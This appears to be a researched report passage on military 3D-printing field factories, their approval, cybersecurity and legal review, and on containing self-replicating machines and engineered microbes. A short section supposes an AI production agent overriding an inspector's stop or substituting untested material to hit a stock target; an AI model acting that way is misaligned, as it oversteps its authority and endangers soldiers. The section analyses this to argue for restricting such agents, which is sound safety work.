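### Xenobots

The most convincing copies in a laboratory came from living cells. Xenobots are small clusters of frog cells that swim by beating tiny hairs on their surface. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) placed 12 of them in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog stem cells. The swimming clusters pushed some of the loose cells into piles, and piles of at least 50 cells could develop into new swimming clusters over five days. No new clusters formed in dishes without xenobots.

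In four of five trials, ordinary round xenobots produced only one generation of offspring, and in the fifth they produced two. Each generation was smaller and less numerous than the last, until the offspring were too small to swim. The team then used a computer to search for better body shapes and found a C-shaped xenobot that collected larger piles and produced up to four generations.

The C-shaped xenobots gathered cells into offspring, but the offspring were round. The scientists had sculpted the parents' improved shape by hand. Unlike von Neumann's machine, a xenobot does not pass on a description of its shape, so a person has to make each new C-shaped one.

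People also supplied the most complicated component, the stem cells, which already have the machinery to live, stick to other cells and grow hairs for swimming. Bacteria, by contrast, make new cells from simple nutrients. The scientists moved each generation to a fresh dish with more loose cells. Fungal contamination ended one trial early.

Kriegman and colleagues suggest that such organisms could do useful work as they multiply, and they simulated xenobots completing small electrical circuits. They discuss the possibility of "exponential utility", but the number of lights the simulated swarm switched on grew with the square of time. In the long run, that is faster than a fixed number of robots could manage, but much slower than repeated doubling.

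Later experiments extended the method to human cells. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* describes swimming clusters grown from adult airway cells. These clusters assemble themselves, which is different from making copies, and are intended for medical use.

### Assembly or chips?

Microchips are the hardest part for a factory to make, but automated assembly is the missing capability that would matter most to an army. It would remove much of the remaining labour from drone production, even if every motor and battery were still imported. A factory also can't copy itself without it, whatever parts it imports. MIT's robots can stack eight modules designed to fit together, but assembling a printer means handling cables, screws, belts and hundreds of other parts, then diagnosing any faults in the finished machine.

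Chips are easier to import because they are light. If each new factory needed 5 kg of them, a one-tonne stock would supply 200 copies. A factory that could make and assemble everything else would multiply for several generations before the chips ran out.

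## Who controls what a field factory makes?

American rules are clearer about who may use a weapon than about who may order a factory to make one. Commanders and operators are responsible for the use of force, and officials review weapons for safety and legality before troops use them. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons does not cover software that selects what a factory produces.

Suppose soldiers at a forward base want 20 interceptor drones with the printed body changed to hold a different explosive charge. Somebody has to approve the new design, release the file to the printer, accept the finished drones, confirm that the altered weapon is lawful, and authorise soldiers to use it. If the factory can build the drones in a day or two, these decisions may take longer than the build.

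### Approving the design

The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* puts one Pentagon official in charge of developing, buying and fielding small drones, except in the largest acquisition programmes. (The Department of War is the current administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Read literally, this authority covers even a drone that a sergeant designs in the field. In practice, the manager's office appears set to stay small and focus on strategy and investment, while the armed services keep most of the purchasing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. An office of that kind is unlikely to review a change to a single drone's body.

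Eaton and Thomas would give lieutenants, captains and sergeants much more freedom, mainly for speed. They also argue that China and Russia would struggle to copy the arrangement because both have been reluctant to trust junior leaders with that freedom.

They also want a digital library of certified designs. This works well for spare parts, because engineers approve a design once and every unit can then print it. But the library can't contain a drone that a unit has just invented, and the ability to invent one is a large part of the case for a field factory. Somebody must either approve a new design within hours or let the unit build it without approval. Eaton and Thomas accept lower durability for expendable drones, which is reasonable for a scout that may crash in a field but less reassuring for a drone with an explosive charge that soldiers have to carry and launch.

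The level of approval could depend on what happens if the item fails. Aboard USS Essex, the crew would have lost an internet connection if the mount for the Starlink terminal had broken, whereas a bad droop stop could have let a helicopter's blades hit the deck. A petty officer could reasonably approve the mount, but an aviation engineer should review the droop stop.

For drones, engineers could also approve limits in advance, such as a maximum weight and a fixed way of attaching the charge. Units could then change anything within those limits. The order for 20 interceptors would still need outside approval, because it changes the charge.

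### Releasing the file

An approved design still has to reach the printer unaltered. In an experiment reported in *dr0wned* (2016), researchers broke into a computer that controlled a 3D printer and altered the design of a quadcopter's propeller. The printed propeller failed in flight and the quadcopter crashed. The paper calls this the first complete attack on a printed part, from the break-in to the destruction of the machine that used the part.

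*A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) classes the attack as sabotage intended to make a part less reliable. The altered design shortened the propeller's fatigue life, or how long it withstands repeated loads before breaking. Such a defect is hard to catch because the part can look right and pass a brief test.

The experiment shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often one would succeed against a well-guarded military network. One altered file in a shared library could weaken the same part at every base that prints it.

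Eaton and Thomas propose protecting the factories with closed networks, or no network connection, and encrypting the design library. Encryption keeps a thief from reading a file, but it doesn't by itself prove that the engineers approved the file. The engineers can show their approval by adding a digital signature, a code computed from the file with a secret key. The printer checks the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the file since it was signed.

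The signature check has to run in the printer or on another trusted machine, because an attacker who controls the ordinary workstation could make it report that every file is genuine. A signature also can't help if somebody altered the design before the engineers signed it, or tampered with the printer.

Disconnecting the printer has a drawback too, because people must then move files on memory sticks or other portable media, which can spread malicious software between machines.

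### The Inspector General's audit

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Cybersecurity of Department of Defense Additive Manufacturing Systems* (2021) found several weaknesses in the Pentagon's 3D-printing systems, including portable media. Auditors examined 73 printers and 46 computers at five sites: a Marine Corps force, two Navy centres, an Air Force maintenance group and the Walter Reed military hospital. They had planned to cover nine sites, but the pandemic restricted their travel.

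| Weakness | Equipment affected |
|---|---|
| Operating system out of date | 35 of 46 computers |
| No regular scans for vulnerabilities | 32 of 46 computers |
| Portable media not properly labelled, tracked or secured | 18 computers and 27 printers |
| No authority to operate | All systems at the time of the visits |

An authority to operate is a senior official's written acceptance of a system's risks after a formal assessment. The sites had not obtained one partly because their staff thought of the printers as tools. Navy engineers compared them to milling and welding machines. Officials also classed the systems as stand-alone and believed this exempted them. The auditors disagreed, because a system that uses a local network or portable media is not stand-alone, and even a stand-alone system needs approval.

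The sites did better on passwords, user accounts, inventories and locks. They quickly corrected the lapses the auditors pointed out, including a computer that anyone could use by touching the keyboard. The auditors examined safeguards, not printed parts, so they did not establish whether anyone had exploited the weaknesses. The sites were not a statistical sample, so the proportions may not hold for the whole department.

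The audit report also describes a 2019 test in which a Defense Department team hacked a printer and had it make new components for itself. The team could then make ceramic body armour with it, which was not in the manufacturer's manual. A supplier's list of approved products therefore doesn't limit what a machine can make once somebody can modify it.

The Inspector General recommended that every printing system obtain an authority to operate, and that the sites update and scan their computers and control their portable media. The Pentagon's chief information officer disagreed with the three recommendations addressed to that office, saying the rules already required all this. The auditors agreed that the rules applied, but said the printers' owners hadn't realised this and needed specific guidance.

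The services promised to comply. The Air Force set a deadline of April 2022 for approving its systems, the Navy set one of June 2022, and the Navy's facilities command set one of the end of 2022. When the Inspector General published the audit, 13 of its 14 recommendations were still open. The Marine force had started the approval process for seven systems in April 2019, and almost two years later the process was still in its early stages, although the force had updated five of its computers.

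There appears to be no public follow-up audit showing whether the services met their deadlines. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster approvals for counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials have 30 days to set up a single process for granting authorities to operate, and aim to approve tested systems within days or weeks. It is unclear whether the process would cover a factory that makes interceptors or only the interceptors. A shorter process could persuade more units to apply, provided that officials still do the checks.

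### Accepting the finished drones

A part printed from a correct file can still be defective. A machinist who mills a bracket starts with metal of known strength, but a printer forms the material and the part at the same time. The part's strength depends on the feedstock, the machine, its settings and any later heat treatment, so qualifying it involves more than approving its shape. Eaton and Thomas note that the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the US armed forces, specified quality-assurance requirements along with the drawings and print files when it awarded its first competitive contract for printed parts in 2024.

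Qualifying each part separately on each model of printer could multiply the work of the Army's Materiel Command. The command qualified 61 parts in 57 days, then received a target of 425 in a year. At its earlier pace it would fall slightly short, qualifying about 390. If it had to qualify each of the 425 parts on three models of printer, it would need 1,275 approvals, which would take more than three years at the same pace.

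The factory also needs a way to catch bad copies of a qualified part. An altered file affects every copy, so breaking a single part in a test can expose the problem, as long as the test reproduces the loads that matter. A faulty machine that spoils parts at random is harder to detect. If a fraction *f* of the parts are bad, the chance of finding at least one bad part in *n* tests is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

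If one part in 20 is bad, a unit would need to test 59 parts for a 95% chance of finding a bad one. A batch of 20 drones is too small for that, especially if each test destroys the part. A small factory would have to rely more on monitoring the machine during the build and on checks that leave the part intact, such as weighing and scanning. These checks can also miss defects, as happened with the titanium helicopter part made during RIMPAC 2026, which passed inspection and then leaked.

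If a unit changes a design in the field, the earlier test results may no longer apply. In the order for 20 interceptors, the new charge might move the drone's centre of gravity and put more load on a joint that was strong enough before. Soldiers could fly the first copy with an inert weight in place of the charge, but one successful flight would reveal little about how the joint wears or how the drone withstands rough handling.

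On a small base, the person who inspects a part may also have designed and printed it, and may urgently need it. An engineer elsewhere could review the test data over a network and would be under less pressure to accept a doubtful part. But this wouldn't be possible if the enemy cut the connection or the unit had disconnected its printer for security.

### Is a redesigned drone a new weapon?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a weapon, so it covers weapons they print as well as those they buy. Ukraine and nearly all NATO members are parties. The United States is not, but it reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policies.

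The article doesn't define how much a weapon must change to count as new. A sensible test is whether the change affects how the weapon injures people or how it finds its target. Lengthening a drone's wings would usually affect neither, but a different explosive charge could change how it injures people. The 20 interceptors should therefore probably have a new review, at least if lawyers haven't already considered the charge for similar use.

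Another treaty, which the United States has joined, bans weapons whose primary effect is to injure people with fragments that X-rays can't detect in the body. This old rule now matters for 3D printing because doctors could have trouble finding pieces of printed nylon. A drone with a nylon body is still lawful if the plastic is incidental to how it works, but a unit that replaced a munition's metal casing with a printed plastic one could create a legal problem, even if the munition's shape stayed the same.

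Hegseth's counter-drone memo would apply to the drones in the example because they are interceptors. According to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, an official announcement reprinted by the St Kitts Nevis Observer, lawyers have about ten days to review such weapons once they have the necessary information. The Air Force's Black Phoenix team took a drone from requirement to flight in 24 hours, so even this accelerated review could take ten times as long as designing and building the weapon. Each design needs only one review, though, and lawyers could avoid most of the delay by reviewing a family of drones and charges before a unit deploys.

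The memo sets a different rule for safety reviews, which the services may not repeat for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The new charge changes the drone's configuration, so its designers could not simply rely on the old review. The announcement does not identify who decides whether smaller changes are material. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the memo (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

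The memo also makes it harder to refuse a request than to grant one. An official who refuses must send a written explanation to a joint task force, and the announcement mentions no similar requirement for approvals. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester alerts the Secretary's office. These rules may prevent needless delay, but they could also discourage a safety officer from rejecting a doubtful redesign. According to the announcement, the memo does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

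### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives, still included the 2023 version in mid-August, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a replacement since.

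Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Production software chooses designs, materials, machines and quantities, but not targets, so the definition doesn't cover it. This is true even if the software orders the production of a thousand armed drones without human supervision.

The directive may still apply to the drones. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), senior officials must review autonomous weapons before the department develops and deploys them. Commanders and operators who authorise or direct the use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Soldiers who change the body of a piloted drone don't turn it into an autonomous weapon unless they also install software that picks its targets. In that case, a review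 by senior officials in Washington is hard to reconcile with a 24-hour design cycle.

The 2012 version of the directive did list infiltration of the industrial supply chain among the possible causes of weapon failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A drone with a sabotaged part, for example, could strike people its operator never meant to hit. But the entry covers faults introduced in production and doesn't address who should decide what to produce.

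The update could widen the directive's scope. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that the definition should include software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Their definition keeps the test of selecting and engaging targets, so it would still exclude production software. But they also write that the directive should cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Software that orders armed drones might meet that description, but so might software that delivers ammunition, which suggests the phrase is too broad to serve as a rule.

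Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a narrower update, because people already confuse the existing categories. A separate rule for production software would probably work better than a wider definition of a weapon. The directive addresses whether a person exercised judgement over the use of force, while a production rule would need to establish who approved the design and how many copies the factory may make.

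### Software that places the orders

One recent Pentagon instruction comes closer to covering production software. Since 8 September 2026, it has required a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to software functions critical to safety or security, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports. Developers must treat all AI-generated code as unverified, remain accountable for it, and keep a record of the AI models they use.

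This rule would apply if a developer used AI to rewrite the program that runs a military factory. It is less clear whether the rule would apply if the factory's AI designed a new drone body. The resulting file contains machine instructions, much like a script, but the rule covers software development, not the design of physical parts. The same instruction bars staff from entering non-public schematics into generative AI tools unless the tools run on the department's own systems and have its approval. A soldier using a commercial chatbot to redesign a broken part would therefore need to be careful about what he uploaded.

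So far, people have kept the final decision, even when chatbots helped match parts to machines at RIMPAC 2026. The risk would grow if an AI agent could place orders itself. An agent that has to keep 200 interceptors in stock might switch to an untested plastic when the approved one ran out, or restart a job that an inspector had stopped. It could do either without any hostile aim, because both would help it reach its target.

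Such an agent could waste scarce feedstock and fill a storeroom with unsafe drones. It could not send them into battle by itself, because people still fit the electronics, attach the charge and authorise the flight. More automated assembly would remove some of these obstacles, so it is important to restrict the agent before that happens. The agent could be allowed to propose orders but not to sign design files, accept parts or raise the quantity limit. A printer that rejects unsigned files would then enforce part of this restriction even if the agent malfunctioned.

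The software's supplier could also make unauthorised changes. NSPM-11 orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would cover an AI production planner, but apparently not a printer's ordinary software.

Requiring a person to approve every order would do little for safety if that person had no time to examine the designs. The RIMPAC network received 2,741 requests in two weeks, or about 196 a day. One officer working eight hours a day would have had less than two and a half minutes for each, too little to examine a design. That time would be better spent reviewing orders for weapons and new designs. Routine spares from a certified library could go through without further review, because engineers have already approved them.

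## Could a self-replicating system be contained?

Containing a self-replicating system means ensuring that it copies itself only where, when and as often as its owners want. Engineers have proposed safeguards for self-replicating machines since the 1980s, but they haven't been able to test them on one because no machine can copy itself yet. Biologists have tested similar safeguards on engineered microbes and counted how many cells got past them.

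### Gray goo

Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularised molecular manufacturing, described the most feared case in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined artificial "bacteria" that could digest almost anything, outcompete real bacteria and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Drexler thought a simple laboratory accident could start this scenario, which people called gray goo.

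Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast such replicators could spread. He assumed a machine of 70 million atoms that copies itself in 100 seconds. Starting from one machine, it would take about 109 doublings to turn all the carbon in living things into replicators, or two to three hours if nothing slowed them down.

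Distance and scarce materials would slow a self-replicating system down. Replicators drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single release point, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced points, so distance protects much better against an accident than against a planned attack. The designs that existed in 2000 used a lot of sulphur, which is scarce in living things and in soil. Gathering it could make each copy take up to 41 times as long, but 109 doublings would still take only about five days.

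Heat is the tightest limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicator releases about 100 megajoules. Living things weigh roughly 5 × 10^15 kg in total, so converting all of them would release 5 × 10^23 joules. In his simple model, an Earth that was 4°C warmer would radiate about 10^16 watts more than it does now, or about a thousand times the power that people generated in 2000. The time needed to release the heat without warming the planet further is therefore

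5 × 10^23 J ÷ 10^16 W = 5 × 10^7 seconds

This is the source of Freitas's estimate of about 20 months. Faster replicators would heat the planet more and be easier to notice. Replicators that consumed all living matter in 12 days would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. Very slow replicators would produce little heat, but plants would grow back behind them unless they removed between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year.

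The heat limit depends on the replicators using energy inefficiently. Drexler thought that molecular machines might eventually need only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, a thousandth of Freitas's figure, which would shrink the time limit in proportion. Freitas replied that nobody had a design that efficient, and that living cells, after billions of years of evolution, use about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon they fix.

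Freitas's own paper also describes a case with very little warning. Airborne replicators made of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen could run on sunlight and multiply until they blocked it. If they were already spread around the world, only three and a half hours would pass between the first detectable dimming and complete cover. Freitas proposed sweeping them from the air with defensive nanorobots launched in 88 kg loads from a million sites, which might work, but only if somebody had built the defence in advance.

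Freitas thought the greatest near-term danger would come from simpler replicators that consume one uniform material, such as tyre rubber or the asphalt in roads. These might also appeal more to an army, since they would damage an enemy's roads and runways without harming living things. But tyres would carry them from road to road, including to the roads of whoever released them.

Drexler later said that accidental gray goo was extremely unlikely. Vandermolen agrees that a working version would be extraordinarily hard to design, but warns that a determined attempt could fail and still produce something dangerous and uncontrollable.

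### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturing does not require general-purpose replicators that can extract their own energy, according to Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006). They concluded that a factory full of fabricators, which depend on outside help, could do the same work.

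Freitas and Merkle describe a design in which replication is confined to two surfaces. Tiny robotic arms on these surfaces build more arms, and their number doubles repeatedly until both surfaces are full. The arms can't make their own parts, which come from a process like the one used to make microchips, and they need outside power and a computer to direct every movement.

Such a factory could still make large things by building tiny parts, joining them into larger ones, and repeating the process. Vandermolen notes that if the parts doubled in size at each stage, 30 stages would lead from a few atoms to an object a metre across.

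Jacobstein says a machine removed from this kind of factory would stop working, like a light bulb pulled from its socket. He reserves the term "autonomous replicator" for a device that contains both the tools and the instructions to build a copy of itself, and a machine that lacks either cannot replicate uncontrollably.

Phoenix and Drexler give manufacturers a good reason not to build free-living replicators, but that reason doesn't apply to anyone who wants one for its own sake. Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated terrorist group could, with considerable difficulty, engineer one as a weapon. Phoenix and Drexler also assume that the factory's owner can always keep it supplied, which an army under blockade may be unable to do.

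### The barriers and their weaknesses

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, began drafting safety guidelines for molecular manufacturing at a workshop in 1999. The guidelines' main rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines are voluntary, and the institute issued version 4 as scorecards that developers could use to assess themselves. Freitas and Merkle report that James Von Ehr, the head of the nanotechnology company Zyvex, wanted research funders, "even military ones", to require a pledge to follow the guidelines before they paid for advanced work.

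Many of the safeguards in the guidelines would also suit a larger self-copying factory. One is to make the system depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that copying stops when the supply does. This fails if the system or its operators find a substitute, steal a stock, or change the design to remove the dependence.

Vandermolen considers a molecular factory that would accept only feedstock containing a controlled additive, so whoever supplied the additive could limit production. He objects that the feedstock would become at least as valuable as oil, which would defeat the purpose of giving the world cheap manufacturing. The high price would also give smugglers and chemists a strong reason to copy the additive.

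Another safeguard keeps the instructions outside the machine. In a "broadcast architecture", a central computer transmits each step in encrypted form, and the machine stores no description of itself. Von Neumann's constructor likewise could not reproduce without its tape. An intruder could defeat this safeguard by stealing the encryption key and setting up another transmitter, or by adding a memory to the machine and recording the instructions.

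For machines that carry their own blueprint, the guidelines recommend encrypting it so that any copying error scrambles all of it. A damaged copy would then fail to work, whereas a small error in an unencrypted blueprint might produce a slightly different machine that still replicates. Encryption would prevent replicators from evolving, but would not stop a person with the key from changing the design.

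A fixed workspace confines the machines physically. SRI's magnetic robots, for example, can't travel beyond their circuit board. This barrier is hard to defeat with software, but a person can build a second workspace and carry machines to it. The barrier would also fail if the factory became able to make workspaces.

Designers could also limit the number of copies or set a termination date, as the guidelines suggest, after which a device stops working. Either limit can fail because of a single faulty copy. Suppose every machine copies itself once per generation, and a counter stops them all after 20 generations, when there are about a million. If one copy in a million has a broken counter, the chance that at least one machine escapes the limit is about 65%, and its descendants would inherit the fault. With a limit of ten generations, there would be only 1,023 copies, and the chance would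 fall to about 0.1%.

The last barrier is a limit on what the factory can make. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a think tank, proposed a sealed "nanofactory" that would be the only molecular manufacturing equipment anyone was allowed to own. It could make many kinds of goods, but built-in restrictions would prevent it from making self-replicating assemblers except under close supervision.

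Vandermolen favours the idea but expects every hacker in the world to attack these factories. He suggests designing the factories to destroy themselves if anyone tries to reach their restricted parts. This would constantly produce broken factories, which he thinks is acceptable because they would be cheap to replace. Replacement would be harder for troops who were cut off, and an enemy who learned how to trigger the self-destruction could use it as a weapon. A single successful hack could also defeat containment, because an unrestricted factory could make others like it.

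The factory would also have to recognise a forbidden product. A user could order the pieces of a replicator separately, mixed with harmless orders, and assemble them elsewhere. A list of permitted designs would be safer than a list of forbidden ones, but it would prevent soldiers from inventing parts in the field. The Defense Department team that hacked a printer showed that restrictions can fail even on today's machines.

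Jacobstein argues that enough redundant layers could make a replicator "arbitrarily safe". This would be true if each layer failed independently. But an insider with the encryption keys might be able to send false instructions, extend the termination date and remove the product restrictions all at once.

### Living systems that DARPA funds

DARPA already funds self-replicating systems in the form of engineered cells. Its Living Foundries programme, begun in the early 2010s, developed microbes that make useful chemicals, normally inside tanks that provide a physical barrier. The Biological Robustness in Complex Settings programme followed in 2014 and aimed to make engineered organisms work reliably and safely outside the laboratory.

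The Engineered Living Materials programme, announced in 2016, comes closest to in-situ manufacturing. Its aim was to develop building materials that could grow on site and repair themselves. With its support, engineers at the University of Colorado Boulder made bricks from photosynthetic bacteria, sand and a gel. They could split a brick in half, add more sand, gel and nutrients, and grow two whole bricks. Repeating this for three generations turned one brick into eight.

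The bacteria copied themselves, but people had to split the bricks and supply nearly all the material to make new ones. The bricks were also strongest when dry, and drying killed many of the bacteria. This was an accidental safeguard, because a finished wall would gradually lose its ability to produce more bricks.

DARPA's Safe Genes programme, which began in 2017 with $65 million over four years, made containment a research goal. Its teams worked on ways to switch gene editing on and off, block it with drugs, and remove engineered genes from a population. DARPA kept the research in contained facilities and ruled out releasing organisms into the environment. The ban on releases lowered the risk during the programme, but a material grown at a forward base could not be kept in a closed laboratory.

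### How often engineered microbes escape

The usual genetic safeguard is to alter a microbe so that it dies without a particular nutrient, which is a "vitamin" in Foresight's sense. *Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments* explains that the microbe may find an ordinary nutrient in soil or food, or obtain it from neighbouring microbes. A synthetic nutrient is safer because it does not occur in nature.

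One method changes the genetic code. Cells read their genes in three-letter words, a few of which mean "stop". Biologists removed one of these stop words from the whole genome of the gut bacterium *E. coli* and changed its meaning to "insert a synthetic amino acid" (amino acids are the building blocks of proteins). They then wrote the word into genes that the cell needs to survive. Without the synthetic amino acid, the cell can't finish the proteins those genes encode.

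*Recent advances in synthetic biosafety* reports that in several strains with one altered protein, fewer than about one cell in a million escaped. *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA* reports that a strain with three altered proteins produced no detected escapees during a week on solid growth medium or 20 days in liquid.

Other safeguards have performed less well. A strain described in *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* produced an escapee about once in every 71,000 cell divisions. *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* reports escape rates for 18 strains that depend on the drug theophylline, but most are upper limits because the test could not detect lower rates.

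Yeast and the soil bacterium *B. subtilis* have produced better results. In *Engineering stringent genetic biocontainment of yeast with a protein stability switch*, Hoffmann and Cai (2024) attached an unstable tag to 775 essential proteins, one per strain, so that the protein would break down unless the yeast received the hormone estradiol. Only three of the proteins were particularly suitable. *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch* used a synthetic amino acid instead, as did the *B. subtilis* experiment in *Titrating bacterial growth and chemical biosynthesis for efficient N-acetylglucosamine and N-acetylneuraminic acid*.

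The US National Institutes of Health recommend that fewer than one engineered cell in 100 million survive. The table applies this limit and the measured rates to a culture of 10^13 cells, or about 100 litres at 100 million cells per millilitre.

| Organism or standard | Escape rate | Escapees among 10^13 cells |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* that produced one escapee per 71,000 divisions | 1.4 × 10^−5 per division | about 140 million |
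| Theophylline-dependent strains | 1.8 × 10^−6 to 2.9 × 10^−5, mostly upper limits | up to 18–290 million |
| National Institutes of Health limit | 10^−8 | 100,000 |
| Estradiol-dependent yeast, best version | below 10^−8 | fewer than 100,000 |
| Yeast dependent on a synthetic amino acid | below about 10^−9 | fewer than about 10,000 |
| *B. subtilis* dependent on a synthetic amino acid | below 3.67 × 10^−10 | fewer than 3,670 |
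| Hypothetical safeguard | 10^−12 | 10 |

Even the hypothetical safeguard, which fails only once in a trillion cells, would leave about ten escapees. The chance of no escapees is e^−10, or about one in 22,000. Escape can therefore be almost certain in a large enough population, even at a very low failure rate. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* likewise concludes that some cells will almost certainly escape a kill switch that relies on a single gene in a population large enough to treat a field.

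Population size is easy to get wrong. *Preparing synthetic biology for the world* calculates that the National Institutes of Health limit would allow up to 1,000 survivors in a two-litre bottle. This figure is based on 100 billion cells, but at the density the article assumes, the bottle holds 200 billion, so the limit would allow up to 2,000 survivors.

An "undetectable" escape rate may also be above zero. If biologists test a billion cells and none escapes, the true rate could still be as high as three in a billion, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a culture of 10^13 cells would contain 30,000 escapees.

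Combining safeguards helps much more if they fail independently. If each of two safeguards fails in one cell in 10^8, both would fail in about one cell in 10^16, and a culture of 10^13 cells would have about a one in 1,000 chance of containing an escapee. But while people supply the nutrient, a cell that has lost one safeguard can keep growing and may later lose the other. If a culture runs long enough for each kind of failure to become ten times as common, double failures become 100 times as common, and the chance of an escapee rises to about one in ten.

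A single mutation can also defeat several safeguards. In cells with the altered genetic code, a mutation can make the cell insert an ordinary amino acid wherever the synthetic one should go. This may restore the function of every altered protein at once, so three altered proteins are not three independent barriers. The designers of the yeast with the synthetic amino acid protected it against this kind of mutation.

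An escaped microbe that no longer needs the synthetic nutrient must still compete with wild microbes adapted to the place where it lands, so an escape is not necessarily a disaster. The danger is greater if its engineered traits help it outgrow them. *Engineering biology applications for environmental solutions* notes that engineered traits can also spread when microbes pass genes to one another, which could happen even if the original strain died out.

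### What changes with large machines

A self-copying factory would be easier to contain than a microbe, mainly because there would be far fewer copies. If a safeguard failed once in a million copies, the chance of at least one failure among a thousand factories would be about 0.1%. Random errors would also matter less, since a computer can check a digital blueprint against the original before using it. The main threat would be people who tampered with the safeguards.

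Slow copying gives the authorities time to respond. NASA's proposed lunar factory would have taken a year of operation to copy itself, while some bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes. If each factory makes one copy a year, destroying half of them every year would stop their number from growing. Freitas derives a similar rule for nanorobots. If a defensive robot needs 10 seconds to disable a replicator that takes 100 seconds to copy itself, defenders with a tenth of the replicators' total mass can contain them.

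A large factory is also easier to see, and satellites could detect the heat from one as big as NASA's lunar seed. But a large factory might still go unnoticed. Ukraine hides drone factories from an enemy that is looking for them, and a self-copying system might be able to spread its equipment among ordinary buildings in the same way.

A self-replicating factory could be contained by making it depend on rare parts such as microchips, much as a microbe can be contained by making it depend on a nutrient it cannot produce. Both barriers can fail if there is another source. A microbe may get the nutrient from its neighbours, and the factory's operators might strip chips from wrecked vehicles or captured drones if the supply stopped. Chips are also light enough to stockpile for many copies of the factory, so a government that relies on this barrier would have to restrict stockpiles as well as shipments.

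### Surviving a cut supply line

A factory that could obtain its own materials, energy and instructions would be ideal for an army whose supply lines might be cut, but its owners could not stop it by cutting off its supplies. DARPA sought some of this independence in its ReSource programme, begun in 2019, which aimed to turn waste such as mixed plastics into water, lubricants and even food so that units could operate for longer without deliveries. A self-replicating factory, which ReSource did not seek to build, would need the same ability to use whatever materials were available.

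Each barrier also gives the enemy something to attack. It could sink the ship that carries the vitamin, jam the broadcast instructions or bomb the fixed workspace. A termination date could arrive during a siege. Commanders would have good reasons to ask for large stocks of the vitamin, stored instructions and a way to override the date. These changes would weaken the barriers even if no one intended to build an uncontrolled replicator.

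Freitas and Merkle recall Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", in which automatic factories keep consuming a country's resources after a war, and the survivors cannot tell them that it is over. Military engineers have to choose whether a real factory should stop when it loses contact, which would make it vulnerable to jamming, or carry on, which might make it impossible to recall.

The conflict is smaller for weapons that spread by copying themselves. *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper from the Foresight Institute's archives, dismisses a freely replicating germ weapon as dangerous to its creators, probably easy to defend against, and useless against an enemy that fights with machines. A government that accepted this reasoning would have little interest in building one, though a terrorist group might reason differently.

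For factories, the simplest way to reduce the conflict is to separate making weapons from making factories. Troops under siege need drones and spare parts, and a factory could produce these from local materials without being able to copy itself. Such factories couldn't replace those that were destroyed, so the army would have to bring more of them at the start.

An army that used self-copying factories could require each one to stop unless it received a signed renewal message every 90 days. How well this worked would depend on the doubling time. A factory that needs a year to copy itself could not finish one copy before the permission expired. With a doubling time of ten days, one factory could become 512 in that period. Even a one-day limit would allow 72 doublings for bacteria that divide every 20 minutes, so lack of food would stop their growth long before the limit did.

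## Could faster weapons production make war more likely?

Even if a self-copying factory stayed under its owner's control, it could make war more likely, because the owner might arm faster than a rival could respond. Nobody can test this on real self-copying factories, so the case rests on strategic reasoning and arithmetic, which suggest that the danger depends on how quickly a build-up doubles compared with how long a rival needs to notice and respond. Today's container factories are far too slow to alarm a rival in this way, but they could become early targets and put merchant ships at risk.

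### Gubrud's argument

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that self-copying production would undermine both arms-race stability and crisis stability. He prepared the paper for a 1997 Foresight Institute conference. The two terms come from Cold War strategy. Arms-race stability means that neither side gains much by building up faster than the other, and crisis stability means that neither gains much by striking first.

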